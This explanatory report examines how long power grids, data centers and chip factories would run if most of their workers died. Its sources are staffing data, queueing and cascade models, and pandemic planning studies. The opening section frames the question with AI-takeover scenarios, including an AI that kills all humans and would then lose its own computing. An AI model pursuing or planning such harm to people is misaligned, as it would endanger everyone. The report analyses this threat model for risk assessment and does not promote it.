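# How long power grids, chip factories and data centers would run after mass human death

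## How computing depends on people at work

Computers depend on people to make their chips, maintain the buildings that house them, and keep electricity supply and demand in balance. If a disaster killed or disabled most of those people, computing would eventually stop. How soon would depend on which jobs went undone and how long each part of the system could run without that work.

The question of how long computing would last without people comes up mostly in debates about AI catastrophe, because some accounts have everyone die at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI looks at least as deadly as the whole of humanity dropping dead in one second. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published a reply arguing that an AI that killed everyone would probably end itself too, because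 people run the power plants, make the spare parts and build the chips. The question also applies to disasters that leave survivors. A scientist at RAND, a US policy research institute, wrote in Scientific American that his team began a study of AI and extinction from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe them out. If many people do survive, how long the machines keep running depends on how many of the survivors can run a turbine or repair a substation. An extreme pandemic, meaning one both far deadlier than COVID-19 and at least as contagious, would remove workers in every region within a short time but leave the equipment intact.

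### Power plants and the grid

A grid stores very little of the power it carries, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. Engineers monitor this balance through the frequency, the rate at which the current alternates, which is 60 cycles a second across North America. When generation falls short, the frequency drops. According to the US Department of Energy's *The Role of a Balancing Authority*, generators can then disconnect to protect themselves, which reduces supply and lowers the frequency further, and the whole grid can go dark unless someone intervenes.

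Grid operators are responsible for preventing this. These are the organizations whose control-room staff keep supply equal to demand minute by minute, and the United States has more than 60 of them. Each day, the staff forecast demand and choose which plants will be online in each hour of the next day. During the day, software called automatic generation control adjusts the plants' output while the staff watch for unexpected problems. If a large plant fails, they call on reserves, some of which can deliver power within 10 minutes and the rest within 30. When reserves run short, they order utilities to cut customers off in rotation, as the Texas grid operator did over three days in February 2021. After a complete collapse, they need a black start, in which hydroelectric or diesel units that can start without outside electricity provide the power to restart the other plants.

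Seven people in one room control New York State's electricity at any given minute, according to *Conductors of the Electric Orchestra* (2018), an article by the state's grid operator, NYISO. Filling seven seats around the clock takes about 30 people working 40 hours a week, or about 35 if each also trains for eight weeks a year, as operators do at PJM. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Its *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026) also mentions a second control room that works in parallel with the main one, and New England's grid operator has a backup center too, according to ISO New England's *What We Do*. A second room helps more after a fire than during a shortage of certified operators, because both rooms need them.

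Power plant crews work rotating shifts of 8 or 12 hours, starting and stopping the machinery and adjusting it when the instruments show a problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* puts the US workforce in 2025 at 29,800 power plant operators, 5,200 nuclear reactor operators and 8,600 distributors and dispatchers, who route power from the plants to substations and users. Coal plants also depend on miners and train crews for fuel, and gas plants depend on the workers who run wells, compressor stations and pipelines. A reactor can go a year or more between refuelings. Dams, wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel deliveries, though they still break down.

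When something breaks, a control room can often route power around the fault, but somebody has to drive out and fix it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers* counts 127,400 US line workers in 2024, roughly three for every operator and dispatcher. They find the fault with test equipment, climb the pole or tower, and replace the cable, switch or voltage regulator. Operators and line workers depend on each other. IBEW Local 1245's *Inside NV Energy's Control Room* (2026), a union's account of a control room in Reno, Nevada, describes operators in constant contact with line crews, substation electricians and plant workers, some of whom work near 500,000 volts.

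### Data centers

A data center is a large industrial building full of servers, storage drives and network hardware. Nearly all the electricity that enters it turns into heat, so the building also contains cooling equipment, which in some designs consumes water. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for the minutes it takes diesel generators to start. The generators then run until they run out of fuel or break down. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the audit commission of the Virginia legislature, found that most operators had seen no more than two minor outages per site in two years, and nearly all of those lasted only a few hours. Such short outages provide little evidence of how backup power would perform over weeks without a grid.

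Technicians, electricians, network engineers and guards work in data centers. Industry representatives told JLARC that a typical center of 250,000 square feet may have about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. If their shifts were spread evenly over the week, about a dozen people would be in the building at any hour. Virginia, home to the largest data center market in the world, has 63 million square feet of data centers. If the same ratio held across all of them, they would have about 12,600 workers. George Mason University (2026) repeats the figure of 50 and describes finished data centers as deliberately designed to need few workers.

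Other estimates are much higher. Uptime Institute's *The people challenge* (2020), a forecast by a firm that advises data center owners, put the worldwide requirement at 2.0 million full-time posts in 2019 and nearly 2.3 million in 2025. That total includes people who design and build data centers, and it covers many small company-owned facilities, each of which needs its own electrician and hardware technician. AI campuses may also need more staff than the Virginia average. Oracle's *AI data centers create local jobs* (2026) promises nearly 8,000 hires across its sites in four states, though a company seeking local goodwill has reason to count generously. The number of staff needed to keep existing servers running for a few months is probably closer to the low figure. Uptime Institute adds that large cloud companies often leave failed equipment in place and deal with it later, so they can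 tolerate some delay in repairs.

### Chips, and the machines that make them

Servers wear out, and their replacements need new chips. Factories called fabs make these chips on silicon wafers. The machines in a fab repeatedly deposit thin layers of material on the wafer, print patterns on them with light (lithography) and etch away what the patterns leave exposed. A leading-edge chip might need thousands of these steps, according to *Semiconductor Fabs I*, an online essay about the equipment.

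Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a chip factory as four stacked levels. Fans at the top keep the air free of particles and at a fixed temperature and humidity. Below them is the clean room, with more than 1,200 production tools. Under that, a level of pumps, transformers and power cabinets supports the tools, and pipes bring them gases and liquids and remove waste. The lowest level holds the electrical panels, chillers and compressors. People work in the clean room and on both levels beneath it. Much of the engineers' work is tracing faults to their causes. For instance, *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a later essay in the series, explains that if the finished transistors switch at the wrong voltage, the engineers suspect one or two particular machines and search their signals and maintenance history for the cause.

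Finished wafers go to assembly and test, usually in another plant and often in another country. Technicians there test each chip and mount it in a protective package with electrical connections, as New Mexico State University's *What are Semiconductors* briefly describes. According to BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, this stage requires less skill and capital than others. Survivors could perhaps relearn it sooner. Capacity is concentrated in mainland China and Taiwan, which the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) projects will keep the largest share of the world's total.

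A fab depends in turn on its suppliers. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* reports that the Dutch company, which makes lithography machines, has 5,100 suppliers of its own. By ASML's accounts, a quarter of its sales that year, €8.2 billion out of €32.7 billion, came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had. Its support engineers run diagnostics and plan preventive maintenance on those machines in the field. Tom's Hardware's *Industry study details semiconductor industry globalization problem* cites an industry count of more than 50 points in the supply chain at which a single region holds over 65% of the world market. Losing one region's specialists could therefore halt production everywhere, even if every other region kept its staff.

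### Operating, repairing and replacing

In every layer people do three kinds of work, and computing can go without each of them for a different length of time.

| Task | Time before its absence tells | Grid | Data center | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | Minutes to days | Balancing supply and demand, calling on reserves, keeping fuel coming | Watching power and cooling, refueling generators | Running tools, correcting processes that drift |
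| Repairing | Weeks to months | Restoring lines, breakers and substations | Swapping failed servers, fans and pumps | Servicing tools, pumps and gas systems |
| Replacing | Years | Installing new transformers and turbines | Installing new servers | Building new tools and fabs |

The times are order-of-magnitude estimates for computing as a whole, and individual cases can fall outside them. A grid on a mild day may need no human decision for hours. Automatic controls handle small imbalances, reserves cover the loss of a plant, and the schedule covers a day. After that, someone has to make the next schedule and deal with whatever the last one did not account for.

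Repairs can wait because engineers build in spare capacity, such as a second power line, a second pump or more servers than the work requires. If 100 components fail each week and the remaining crews can fix 60, the backlog of failed components grows by 40 a week. Customers may notice nothing until a component and its backup have both failed.

Replacing transformers and chip factories is slow even with everyone at work. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, reported waits of two to four years for a new transformer, up from months in 2020. *Transformers in 2026*, a market survey by the trade magazine POWER, gives average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*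 (2026) still reported waits of up to four years this May. One broker told POWER that there was no real shortage and he could deliver in 12 to 14 months once a buyer approved the drawings. Even that is a long wait, and it depends on a fully staffed factory. By Intel's figures, a new chip factory takes three to five years and about 6,000 construction workers to build.

A chip factory that loses its operators stops producing almost at once, but servers keep running on the chips already installed. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of processor that does most AI work, lasts about five to seven years, so the loss of every chip factory would take years to have its full effect. Losing the grid would shut down data centers as soon as their batteries and diesel ran out, even if their chips had five years of life left. Repair crews become the limit only if enough operators survive to keep the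 grid up, and the ability to make new chips matters only if enough repair crews survive as well.

### Who counts as lost

Workforce loss means the share of qualified staff who cannot or will not work. It includes people who have died, people who are sick, people at home with sick relatives or with children whose schools have closed, and people who stay away because they fear infection. Each absence leaves a control room shift equally short of staff, whatever the reason. In a pandemic these causes overlap in time, so the share of staff missing at the peak can be far larger than the share who die.

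The reason workers are absent matters a great deal later. Sick workers mostly recover and frightened ones may return when the danger passes, so for some weeks their employers can cover for them with overtime and by postponing work that can wait. Grid operators already suspend regular maintenance when they expect a power shortage. If the missing workers are dead, the postponed maintenance still comes due, and fewer people remain to do it.

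Employers could not replace these workers quickly. Plant operators and dispatchers typically need several years of on-site training to become fully competent, and line workers need three or four years before they can work without supervision. A reactor operator's license is valid at only one plant, so a surviving operator could not simply move to a plant that had lost its own. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 3,400 openings a year for plant operators, distributors and dispatchers. If half of the 43,700 people in these jobs died, replacing them at that rate would take more than six years. Replacing half of the line workers, at 10,700 openings a year, would take about six. Survivors would cut corners and train people faster, and a smaller population would need less power. But novices learn these trades from experienced workers, half of whom would also be dead.

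Chipmaking would probably be worse off. AI Impacts argues that much of the necessary knowledge is local, exists only in engineers' heads and is taught through apprenticeship. The industry was short of people even in normal times. In a survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), US chip companies ranked finding workers and keeping skilled ones as their two greatest challenges, ahead of foreign competition.

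### What evidence there is

No modern society has lost most of its technical workforce at once, so the evidence on how long its computers would run is indirect. Mathematical models can show whether service declines in step with staffing or collapses past a failure threshold, a level of workforce loss beyond which a small further loss causes a large fall in service. Their results depend on the assumptions used. Government planning studies show what levels of absence officials and utilities thought they could manage. COVID-19 showed how grids and chip factories coped with staff losses that were small and mostly temporary. Strikes and power cuts at chip factories show how much a factory can do without its staff or its electricity, but only for short periods.

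Staffing records and hardware failure data from data centers show how often machines break, which helps estimate how soon a lack of maintenance would cause serious problems. The closest precedents for a permanent loss of staff are a few places that lost much of their skilled workforce for good through war, emigration or economic collapse, although most could still get parts and help from outside. Estimates of how long a grid would run with nobody on site or controlling it remotely rest entirely on the judgment of engineers who know how grids behave, because they have never been able to test this on a whole grid.

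## Models of how infrastructure fails as its workforce shrinks

A power company's output may not fall in proportion to its staff. A company that lost 30% of its workers might deliver as much electricity as before, because companies employ more qualified people than they need on an ordinary day. It might also deliver none, if nobody left knew how to do one indispensable job.

Four simple models help show when a threshold appears. They cover empty seats in a control room, repairs that fall behind, shortages that spread between industries, and products that a single mistake can ruin. The numbers in the worked examples are invented for illustration unless they have a cited source.

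### Filling a shift

Suppose that n people can do a job, that at least k of them must be available to keep it going around the clock, and that each is available with probability p. If one person's absence has no bearing on another's, the probability that the job has cover is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. The table gives the result for a post with six qualified people that needs three of them, and for ten such posts that must all have cover at once.

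| Average share of staff absent | Chance that one post has cover | Chance that all ten have cover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.015 |
| 70% | 0.26 | 0.000001 |

At 40% absence, a common planning assumption, a single post is still covered about four times in five. But a grid needs many posts covered at once, so their probabilities multiply. The chance that all ten posts are covered falls from 84% at 20% absence to 14% at 40%, and to about one in a million at 70%.

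Government forecasts for influenza fall near the top of that slope. According to *Pandemic influenza*, a review of what a pandemic would mean for occupational medicine, the Public Health Agency of Canada expected 15% to 27% of workers to be absent at the peak. The chance that all ten posts are covered is 0.94 at 15% absence and 0.60 at 27%.

The formula holds only if absences are independent, and in a pandemic they would not be. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) points out that control room operators work in close quarters, which raises their chance of exposure. Other causes of absence, such as closed schools, also affect many people in the same week.

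In the extreme case, the six people in a room are either all available or all absent. With 10% absence on average, this raises the chance of losing cover from about one in 800 to one in ten. If ten rooms have separate outbreaks of this kind, the chance that all ten have cover drops from 0.99 to 0.35. At very high absence, the effect reverses slightly. With 70% absence on average, a room has cover 30% of the time in the extreme case, compared with 26% if absences are independent, because all six people are sometimes available. Real absences would fall somewhere between independence and this extreme.

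Employers can reduce the clustering by keeping teams apart. *Evaluating Temporal Factors in Combined Interventions of Workforce Shift and School Closure* simulated an influenza epidemic in which workers took turns staying away from work. This reduced the share of people infected from 44.5% to between 36.5% and 44.2%, with the best result when the shifts began very early and continued for ten weeks. These modest gains are for the whole population. A control room would benefit more from separate teams, because one outbreak could no longer remove its whole staff.

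### Falling behind on repairs

A shortage of repair crews takes longer to matter than an empty control room, and a second model shows how much longer. Suppose a utility has 100 crews, each of which fixes one fault a week, and 80 new faults appear every week. The repair backlog then changes by a simple rule:

backlog next week = backlog this week + 80 − number of working crews,

and it cannot fall below zero. The utility can lose 20 crews and still keep up. If it loses 40, the backlog grows by 20 faults a week for as long as the shortage lasts.

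Faults arrive unevenly, so a backlog forms slightly before the number of crews falls to the threshold. If faults and repair times vary randomly, as standard queueing theory assumes, almost no faults are waiting for repair with 100 crews. On average, about 30 are waiting with 82 crews and about 70 with 81.

Beyond the threshold, the model also estimates how long the grid would keep running. Suppose the grid can carry 500 open faults before large areas lose power. With 25% of crews lost, the backlog reaches 500 after almost two years. With 40% lost, it takes 25 weeks, and with 60% lost, about 12 weeks. A utility slightly past its threshold could therefore appear to work normally for a long time.

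Eight weeks at 40% absence leave 160 open faults, which the full workforce clears in another eight weeks if the missing crews come back. If the missing crews are dead, the backlog keeps growing until the utility abandons part of its network or trains new crews.

The example leaves out postponed maintenance, which would push the number of new faults above 80 a week. It also ignores teamwork. Wormuth, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics*, note that utility workers often work in teams for safety. If a crew needs two people and each is present 80% of the time, only 64% of crews are complete on a given day, although a sensible manager would pair up workers whose partners are absent. The paper also notes that many utility employees have one job in normal weather and another after a storm. This helps in a hurricane, but in a pandemic each of these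 employees who is absent leaves two jobs undone.

### Losses that spread between industries

A utility with enough operators and crews still needs fuel, telephone lines and spare parts from companies that have lost workers too. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, traced such losses with an input-output model, a standard tool of economics built from tables of what each industry buys from every other. Their model tracks inoperability, the share of its normal output that an industry fails to produce:

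q = Aq + c.

Here q lists the inoperability of each industry, c is the direct loss to each, and A records how strongly each depends on the others. *Pandemic Recovery Analysis Using the Dynamic Inoperability Input‐Output Model* (Santos, Orsi and Bond, 2009) extended the model to pandemics by adding the loss of workers.

Suppose the power industry loses 0.4 points of output for every point that telecommunications loses, and telecommunications loses 0.5 points for every point of lost power. Missing staff cost each of them 20% directly. The equations are

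q₁ = 0.4q₂ + 0.2 and q₂ = 0.5q₁ + 0.2,

and the solution is q₁ = 0.35 and q₂ = 0.375. Dependence has nearly doubled the damage. But if the direct shock doubles to 40%, the losses simply double too, to 0.70 and 0.75. Each further point of workforce loss costs as much as the one before until an industry has no output left. The model is linear, so it has no failure threshold.

Applications of the model show the same straight line. Orsi and Santos (2009), in *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia*, ran 10,000 simulations of a four-week pandemic at each of three attack rates (the share of people who fall ill). At rates of 15%, 25% and 35%, the worst-hit industry lost about 14%, 24% and 34% of its output at the peak. This pattern comes from the model's equation, so it isn't evidence that real services would decline smoothly. Orsi and Santos acknowledge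 that their results are hard to verify, though the total cost came close to a Congressional Budget Office estimate. In their simulations, all the missing workers return on day 28, so the model would have to be changed to represent mass death.

A more serious problem for utilities is that the model measures dependence on workers in money. Orsi and Santos put the "reliance on workforce" of professional services at 46% and that of real estate at 4%. *A stochastic recovery model of influenza pandemic effects on interdependent workforce systems* (El Haimar and Santos, 2015) bases such shares on employment and income statistics, so an industry with expensive equipment and a small payroll appears to need its workers very little. New York's 30 or so grid controllers earn a negligible share of the value of the state's electricity, but the grid could not run for long without them. *Epidemiological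 and economic impact of COVID-19 in the US* (Chen, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) used the same model and found the worst losses in industries with highly valued jobs, such as professional services. That finding may be right as economics, but it is a poor guide to which absences would stop the power.

The linear model acquires a threshold if industries become more dependent on each other as losses grow. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) lets the coefficients in A change with the level of inoperability. Suppose the coefficients in the example above rise to 0.8 and 0.9 once the supplying industry has lost more than 40% of its output, perhaps because its customers have used up their reserves. A direct shock of 20% still gives losses of 35% and 37.5%. A shock of 22% pushes telecommunications losses just past 40%, which pushes power losses past 40% too,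 and both industries end at zero output.

Collapse can be even more abrupt in networks. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which every node depends on one node in the other, such as power stations that need computers for control and computers that need the stations for electricity. When some stations fail, their partner computers fail too. The losses cut other stations off from the main body of the grid, and in the model those stations and their partners also count as failed. That isolates more computers, and the cascade continues until the two networks share a stable core or nothing remains.

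Buldyrev and colleagues found that two randomly wired networks that depend on each other, with an average of *a* links per node, collapse when the share of nodes that survive the initial failure falls below 2.4554/*a*. A single network keeps a connected core until that share falls to 1/*a*. With four links per node, a single network can lose 75% of its nodes before the core disappears, but the pair collapses at a loss of about 39%. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31% to almost none. Hubs with many links make a single network robust to random failures but make a pair more fragile, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network.

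Unlike the networks in this model, real grids have substations with batteries, crews who can operate switches by hand, and isolated power stations that can sometimes keep supplying their own towns. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) also models networks that depend only partly on each other, which is more realistic. The nodes are not workers, so converting a 39% loss of nodes into a share of staff would require knowing how many missing people disable a node, which Buldyrev and colleagues did not try to estimate.

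One model in this group has been tested against a real loss of labor. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) simulated 55 British industries day by day during the 2020 lockdown. Each industry's output was the smallest of three amounts: what its available workers could make, what its stock of inputs allowed, and what customers ordered. What workers could make fell in proportion to the labor lost, so any sudden stop came from an input running out. To identify the essential inputs, the researchers asked industry analysts whether production could continue for two months without each one. Steelmaking, for example, requires iron and energy but can continue without restaurants.

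In May 2020 they forecast a 21.5% fall in British GDP, and the official estimate was 22.1%. When they treated every input as indispensable and the shocks as severe, the simulated economy collapsed almost completely. When they treated all inputs as interchangeable and the shocks as small, the simulated recession was much milder than the real one. Inventories let firms keep operating for a while without deliveries, and better data on them improved the results.

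This is encouraging for the method, but the lockdown was a poor test of whether it would work for mass death. The workers were still alive, and in the scenario based on British rules, utilities kept their whole workforce. Pichler and colleagues also assumed that imports never run short, which would be unrealistic for chip factories with suppliers around the world.

### Work in which every step must succeed

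In some work, one bad step spoils all the others. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model of such work after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB.

The letters have new meanings here. There are n tasks, k is the amount of capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if everyone works perfectly. Each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after one worker's task. A worker with q = 0.95 might do the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%.

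Because the q's multiply, small declines in skill can greatly reduce output. With 20 tasks, a fall in every q from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts output from 82% of the maximum to 36%. Chipmaking is even more sensitive because it has thousands of steps. With 1,000 steps, 90% of the product survives if each step has a success rate of 99.99%, 37% survives at 99.9%, and about 0.004% survives at 99%. Novices who replaced dead experts could easily have success rates as low as 99%.

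Kremer cites a comparison that shows why intact machines would not guarantee the old output after a loss of staff. Early in the twentieth century, a textile worker in New England did as much work as 2.3 German workers or nearly six Greek or Japanese workers on the same equipment. Kremer was mainly interested in why some countries are so much richer than others, however, and none of the patterns he explains involved a sudden loss of workers. He also allows that each pattern may have other causes.

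In Kremer's model, extra workers cannot make up for lower skill, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second kind of work, in which two mediocre workers equal one excellent worker. Clearing branches away from power lines is probably this second kind, while a black start seems closer to Kremer's case. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, by a different Jones (Charles Jones, 2007), argues that links between firms multiply the damage from weak points, since one firm's spoiled output is another firm's input.

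Inspection reduces the effect somewhat. In a variant of Kremer's model, workers who detect a defect at one stage stop working on the item. The most skilled people are then most useful at the final stages, where a mistake destroys the most work. Managers with few experts left could also assign them to the final stages.

### When a rare skill disappears

A plant can have enough staff overall and still fail because it has lost the few people with a rare skill. Suppose a plant with 100 staff depends on five unusual skills, each held by only two people. If 30% of the staff die at random, the remaining 70 may be plenty for most of the work, but the chance that at least one person with each skill survives is only 0.91⁵, or 62%. If half the staff die, it is 24%. The plant may therefore stop running at a far lower death rate than its headcount suggests.

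Each power plant relies on only a handful of control-room operators, according to Electricity Forum's *America's Electricity is Safe From the Coronavirus—for Now*, which quotes the head of the New York Power Authority, a state-owned electricity company, calling his operators "very, very critical". Electricity Forum's *The Power Sector's Most Crucial COVID-19 Mitigation Strategies* describes an industry guide that raises the same concern about control centers. The electricity industry's research institute found that every power plant counted its operators as essential, while the numbers of maintenance workers, chemists and engineers on site ranged from minimum to normal staffing (EPRI 2020).

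Some rare knowledge isn't tied to a job title. For instance, a technician may be the only person who remembers why a relay has an odd setting. Wormuth and colleagues call the loss of institutional knowledge a devastating risk in a pandemic and expect a utility would have to spend massive sums to regain it.

### What moves the threshold

Longer shifts prolong operation the most in a control room. Staffing seven seats around the clock takes 1,176 hours of work a week. The earlier estimate for New York, which includes training time, was a pool of 35 operators. On 40-hour weeks, about 30 people can fill the seats, so the pool can lose 14%. On 60-hour weeks, 20 people are enough, and it can lose 43%. On 84-hour weeks, with a 12-hour shift every day, 14 people are enough, and it can lose 60%. These figures leave no margin for illness, assume that anyone can take any seat, and ignore the mistakes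 that exhausted people make. Operators might sustain 84-hour weeks for a month, but hardly for years.

Cross-training has a similar effect. The ten posts in the shift model had 60 qualified people in total and needed 30. At 40% absence, all ten posts are covered 14% of the time if each person can do only one job, and more than 95% of the time if everyone can do every job. At 70% absence, even full cross-training keeps all ten covered only about 0.1% of the time, so it raises the level of absence the posts can withstand but does not remove the limit.

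Adding two retirees to the pool for each of the ten posts would raise the 14% to 60%, if they were available as often as everyone else. How many retirees would survive depends on the disease. Older people are often at greater risk, but Wormuth and colleagues report that 80% of deaths in the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic were among people under 65.

Lower demand helps a shrinking workforce little at first, but more over months. Ontario's electricity use fell by about 10% in the strictest phase of its 2020 lockdown, and Wormuth and colleagues describe the drop as an extra strain on operators, who had to cut generation sharply. A grid that loses half its customers still needs every operator position filled. Over time, though, a smaller population needs less fuel and fewer power plants, and a utility can switch off lines that serve nobody. In the repair example, shutting down enough equipment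 to reduce new faults from 80 a week to 60 would raise the threshold from 20% of crews lost to 40%.

### Which numbers are real

Some of the quantities in these models come from records, but the ones that fix the threshold mostly do not.

| Model | Known from records | Still a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Shift cover | Seats and normal staffing at some grid operators; absence in mild pandemics | The fewest people who could run a control room for months; how far absences cluster |
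| Repair queue | Numbers of line workers; fault rates and repair times in normal years | Fault rates after long neglect; how many open faults a grid can carry |
| Dependence between industries | Payments between industries; British output in 2020 | Physical dependence at high losses; how many missing staff disable a site |
| O-ring | Differences in productivity on the same machines | Success rates when novices take over from experts |

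Data from past pandemics cannot fill these gaps because too few workers were absent. El Haimar and Santos cite an estimate that the 2009 H1N1 pandemic caused about 13% of workers to miss work, only slightly more than in an ordinary influenza season, and that these absences totaled 0.2% of the year's workdays. Even if 13% had been absent on the same day, all ten posts in the shift model would have been covered 97% of the time, and the repair crews would have kept up. Wormuth and colleagues found no widespread effect on power grids from any outbreak in the two decades before COVID-19. That record is equally consistent with failure thresholds of 20% and 60%.

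## Planning studies, from 40% absence to an extreme pandemic

Recent pandemics kept too few people from work to show what level of absence would make these systems fail, so officials have tried to estimate it by asking the people who run the equipment. In May 2006, during a scare over avian influenza, the US secretaries of health and homeland security asked the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), the presidential council that later reported on the transformer shortage, which workers should get scarce vaccine and antiviral drugs first. NIAC's *Prioritization of Critical Infrastructure for a Pandemic Outbreak in the United States* (2007) gives each industry's count of its most essential workers.

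### The 40% assumption

Before starting its study, the council agreed on a pandemic scenario, taking many of the assumptions from existing federal plans. Nobody would be immune, and vaccine would be scarce. About 30% of the population would fall ill, including 20% of working adults during an outbreak in their community. Absence from work could reach 40% at the peak, which would last six to eight weeks in any one place. There might be several waves, each lasting two to three months.

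At most half of the absent 40% would be ill with the pandemic disease, since only 20% of working adults would catch it during the outbreak. The rest would stay home to care for family, out of fear, or because they mistook ordinary influenza for the pandemic kind. The council did not list death as a reason for absence. If nearly everyone comes back, an employer loses about 6% of a year's work to eight weeks of 40% absence, and about 18% to three such waves. If 40% of its staff died, it would lose 40% of its working time every year until it had trained replacements.

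Federal modelers considered a similar worst case. NISAC's *National Population, Economic, and Infrastructure Impacts of Pandemic Influenza with Strategic Recommendations* (2007), a two-year study, covers outbreaks on the scale of seasonal influenza, the pandemics of the late 1950s and 1968, and the pandemic of 1918. Even the 1918 pandemic killed only a few percent of the Americans it infected.

### How each industry counted its critical staff

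The council sent its survey to 518 industry representatives. Only 29% replied, and three industries supplied 90% of the answers, so the council filled the gaps with a one-day workshop and weekly calls with experts. Nearly all the participants came from large companies. Small firms that are the only source of some part or chemical were not directly represented, although the council warned that losing one could cause disruption nationwide.

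Each industry sorted its critical staff into up to three tiers. Across all industries, Tier 1 included more than 12 million people, and the three tiers together included nearly 17 million. About 9 million of the Tier 1 workers were in healthcare and emergency services, which left about 3.4 million in all other industries. In the letter accompanying the study, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (2007) called these totals a baseline for others to refine. The industries that matter most to computing reported the following figures.

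| Industry | All staff | Tier 1 | All tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, except nuclear | 1,600,000 | 50,000 (3%) | 375,000 (23%) |
| Nuclear | 175,000 | 86,000 (49%) | 86,000 (49%) |
| Communications | 1,820,000 | 396,000 (22%) | 796,000 (44%) |
| Information technology | 8,490,000 | 693,000 (8%) | 2,359,000 (28%) |

Much of the spread from 3% to 49% comes from differences in definition. The electricity industry reserved Tier 1 for highly skilled people who would be very difficult to replace: operators of power plants, substations and networks, technicians who look after substations and remote-control systems, and line mechanics who respond to outages. It put maintenance mechanics and engineers in Tier 2. The nuclear industry also included its engineers, guards and refueling contractors in Tier 1, so it claimed more top-priority workers than the rest of the electricity industry, although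 reactors produced only about a fifth of the country's power.

The electricity industry also gave something close to a failure threshold. With 40% of its Tier 1 staff absent, it expected "serious deterioration of electric power stability". With 40% of Tier 2 absent, it expected to keep supplying electricity, but less of it. It published no calculation for either judgment, and 40% was the level the council had already told everyone to plan for. The emergency services used 30% as their cutoff. The council did not ask any industry what would happen at 60% or 80% absence.

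The nuclear industry's figures give a better idea of how long plants could run because they include durations. Representatives of all 64 nuclear sites estimated that 37,000 people could keep the reactors running for one to two months if regulators relaxed some administrative rules. With another 10,000 specialists at company headquarters and equipment suppliers, the reactors could run for four to six months.

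The remaining 39,000 were there for refueling. About 26 reactors shut down to refuel every spring and another 26 every autumn, and each site then takes on some 1,500 contractors, inspectors and construction workers. Companies can move a refueling date by only about a month. If a pandemic arrived in one of those seasons and the contractors stayed away, the industry expected to be unable to restart the 26 reactors, a quarter of the fleet. If all the contractors had died, the country would lose its entire nuclear fleet in about two years, even if every control-room operator survived, because each reactor needs refueling every 18 to 24 months.

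Communications companies put the staff who manage and repair the networks in Tier 1. Some based their estimates partly on their experience of strikes. They also expected heavier network use because people would be working from home.

The information technology count is harder to use because the industry ranked people by how much they needed a vaccine. Support staff who had to be on site came first, and those who could work remotely ranked lower because they could avoid infection at home. Tier 1 might therefore omit an engineer who kept a cloud service running remotely, even if the service would fail without her.

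When the council asked what each industry needed from the others, most put electricity at or near the top. Communications companies listed power, fuel, transportation and water, in that order. Energy companies listed electricity, fuel, water and telecommunications. The council also wanted to know how many businesses had generators and how many days or weeks their fuel would last. Most respondents had no time to find out, so the study lacks an estimate of how long generator fuel would last, which is the figure that matters most to data centers.

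### Coal, and the warnings to grid companies

*Pandemic Influenza, Electricity, and Coal Supply Chain*, a study from the University of Minnesota's center for infectious disease policy (CIDRAP), warned that a pandemic would probably break links in the coal supply chain and could endanger the power supply in most of the United States. Two train derailments in 2005 left many power plants with less than 10 days of coal by September, and some with only two, according to Power Magazine's account of the study. The railroads still had their crews at the time. Gas has since replaced much of the coal, but gas plants usually keep no comparable fuel stock and depend on daily pipeline deliveries.

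The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, or NERC, writes and enforces the reliability rules for the continent's grid. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, NERC (2009) sent power companies a guide to handling mild, moderate and severe absenteeism, with steps such as restricting work to essential business. It advised them not to take these steps too early, partly because they cannot put off maintenance indefinitely. In a second advisory that October, NERC (2009) told companies it expected them to have pandemic plans already.

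In November 2009, NERC and the Department of Energy held a workshop on rare events that could cripple the grid. About 110 people from government and the power industry attended the closed meeting, according to ASIS International's *Report Ponders How to Keep the Lights on When a Catastrophic Event* (2010). The resulting summary, NERC and the U.S. Department of Energy's *High-Impact, Low-Frequency Event Risk to the North American Bulk Power System* (2010), treats pandemic illness as one of three main dangers, along with coordinated attacks and electromagnetic disturbances from solar storms or high-altitude nuclear explosions. The organizers concluded that such events could do long-term, catastrophic damage. Like the council's study, the summary relied on the opinions of people who knew the industry.

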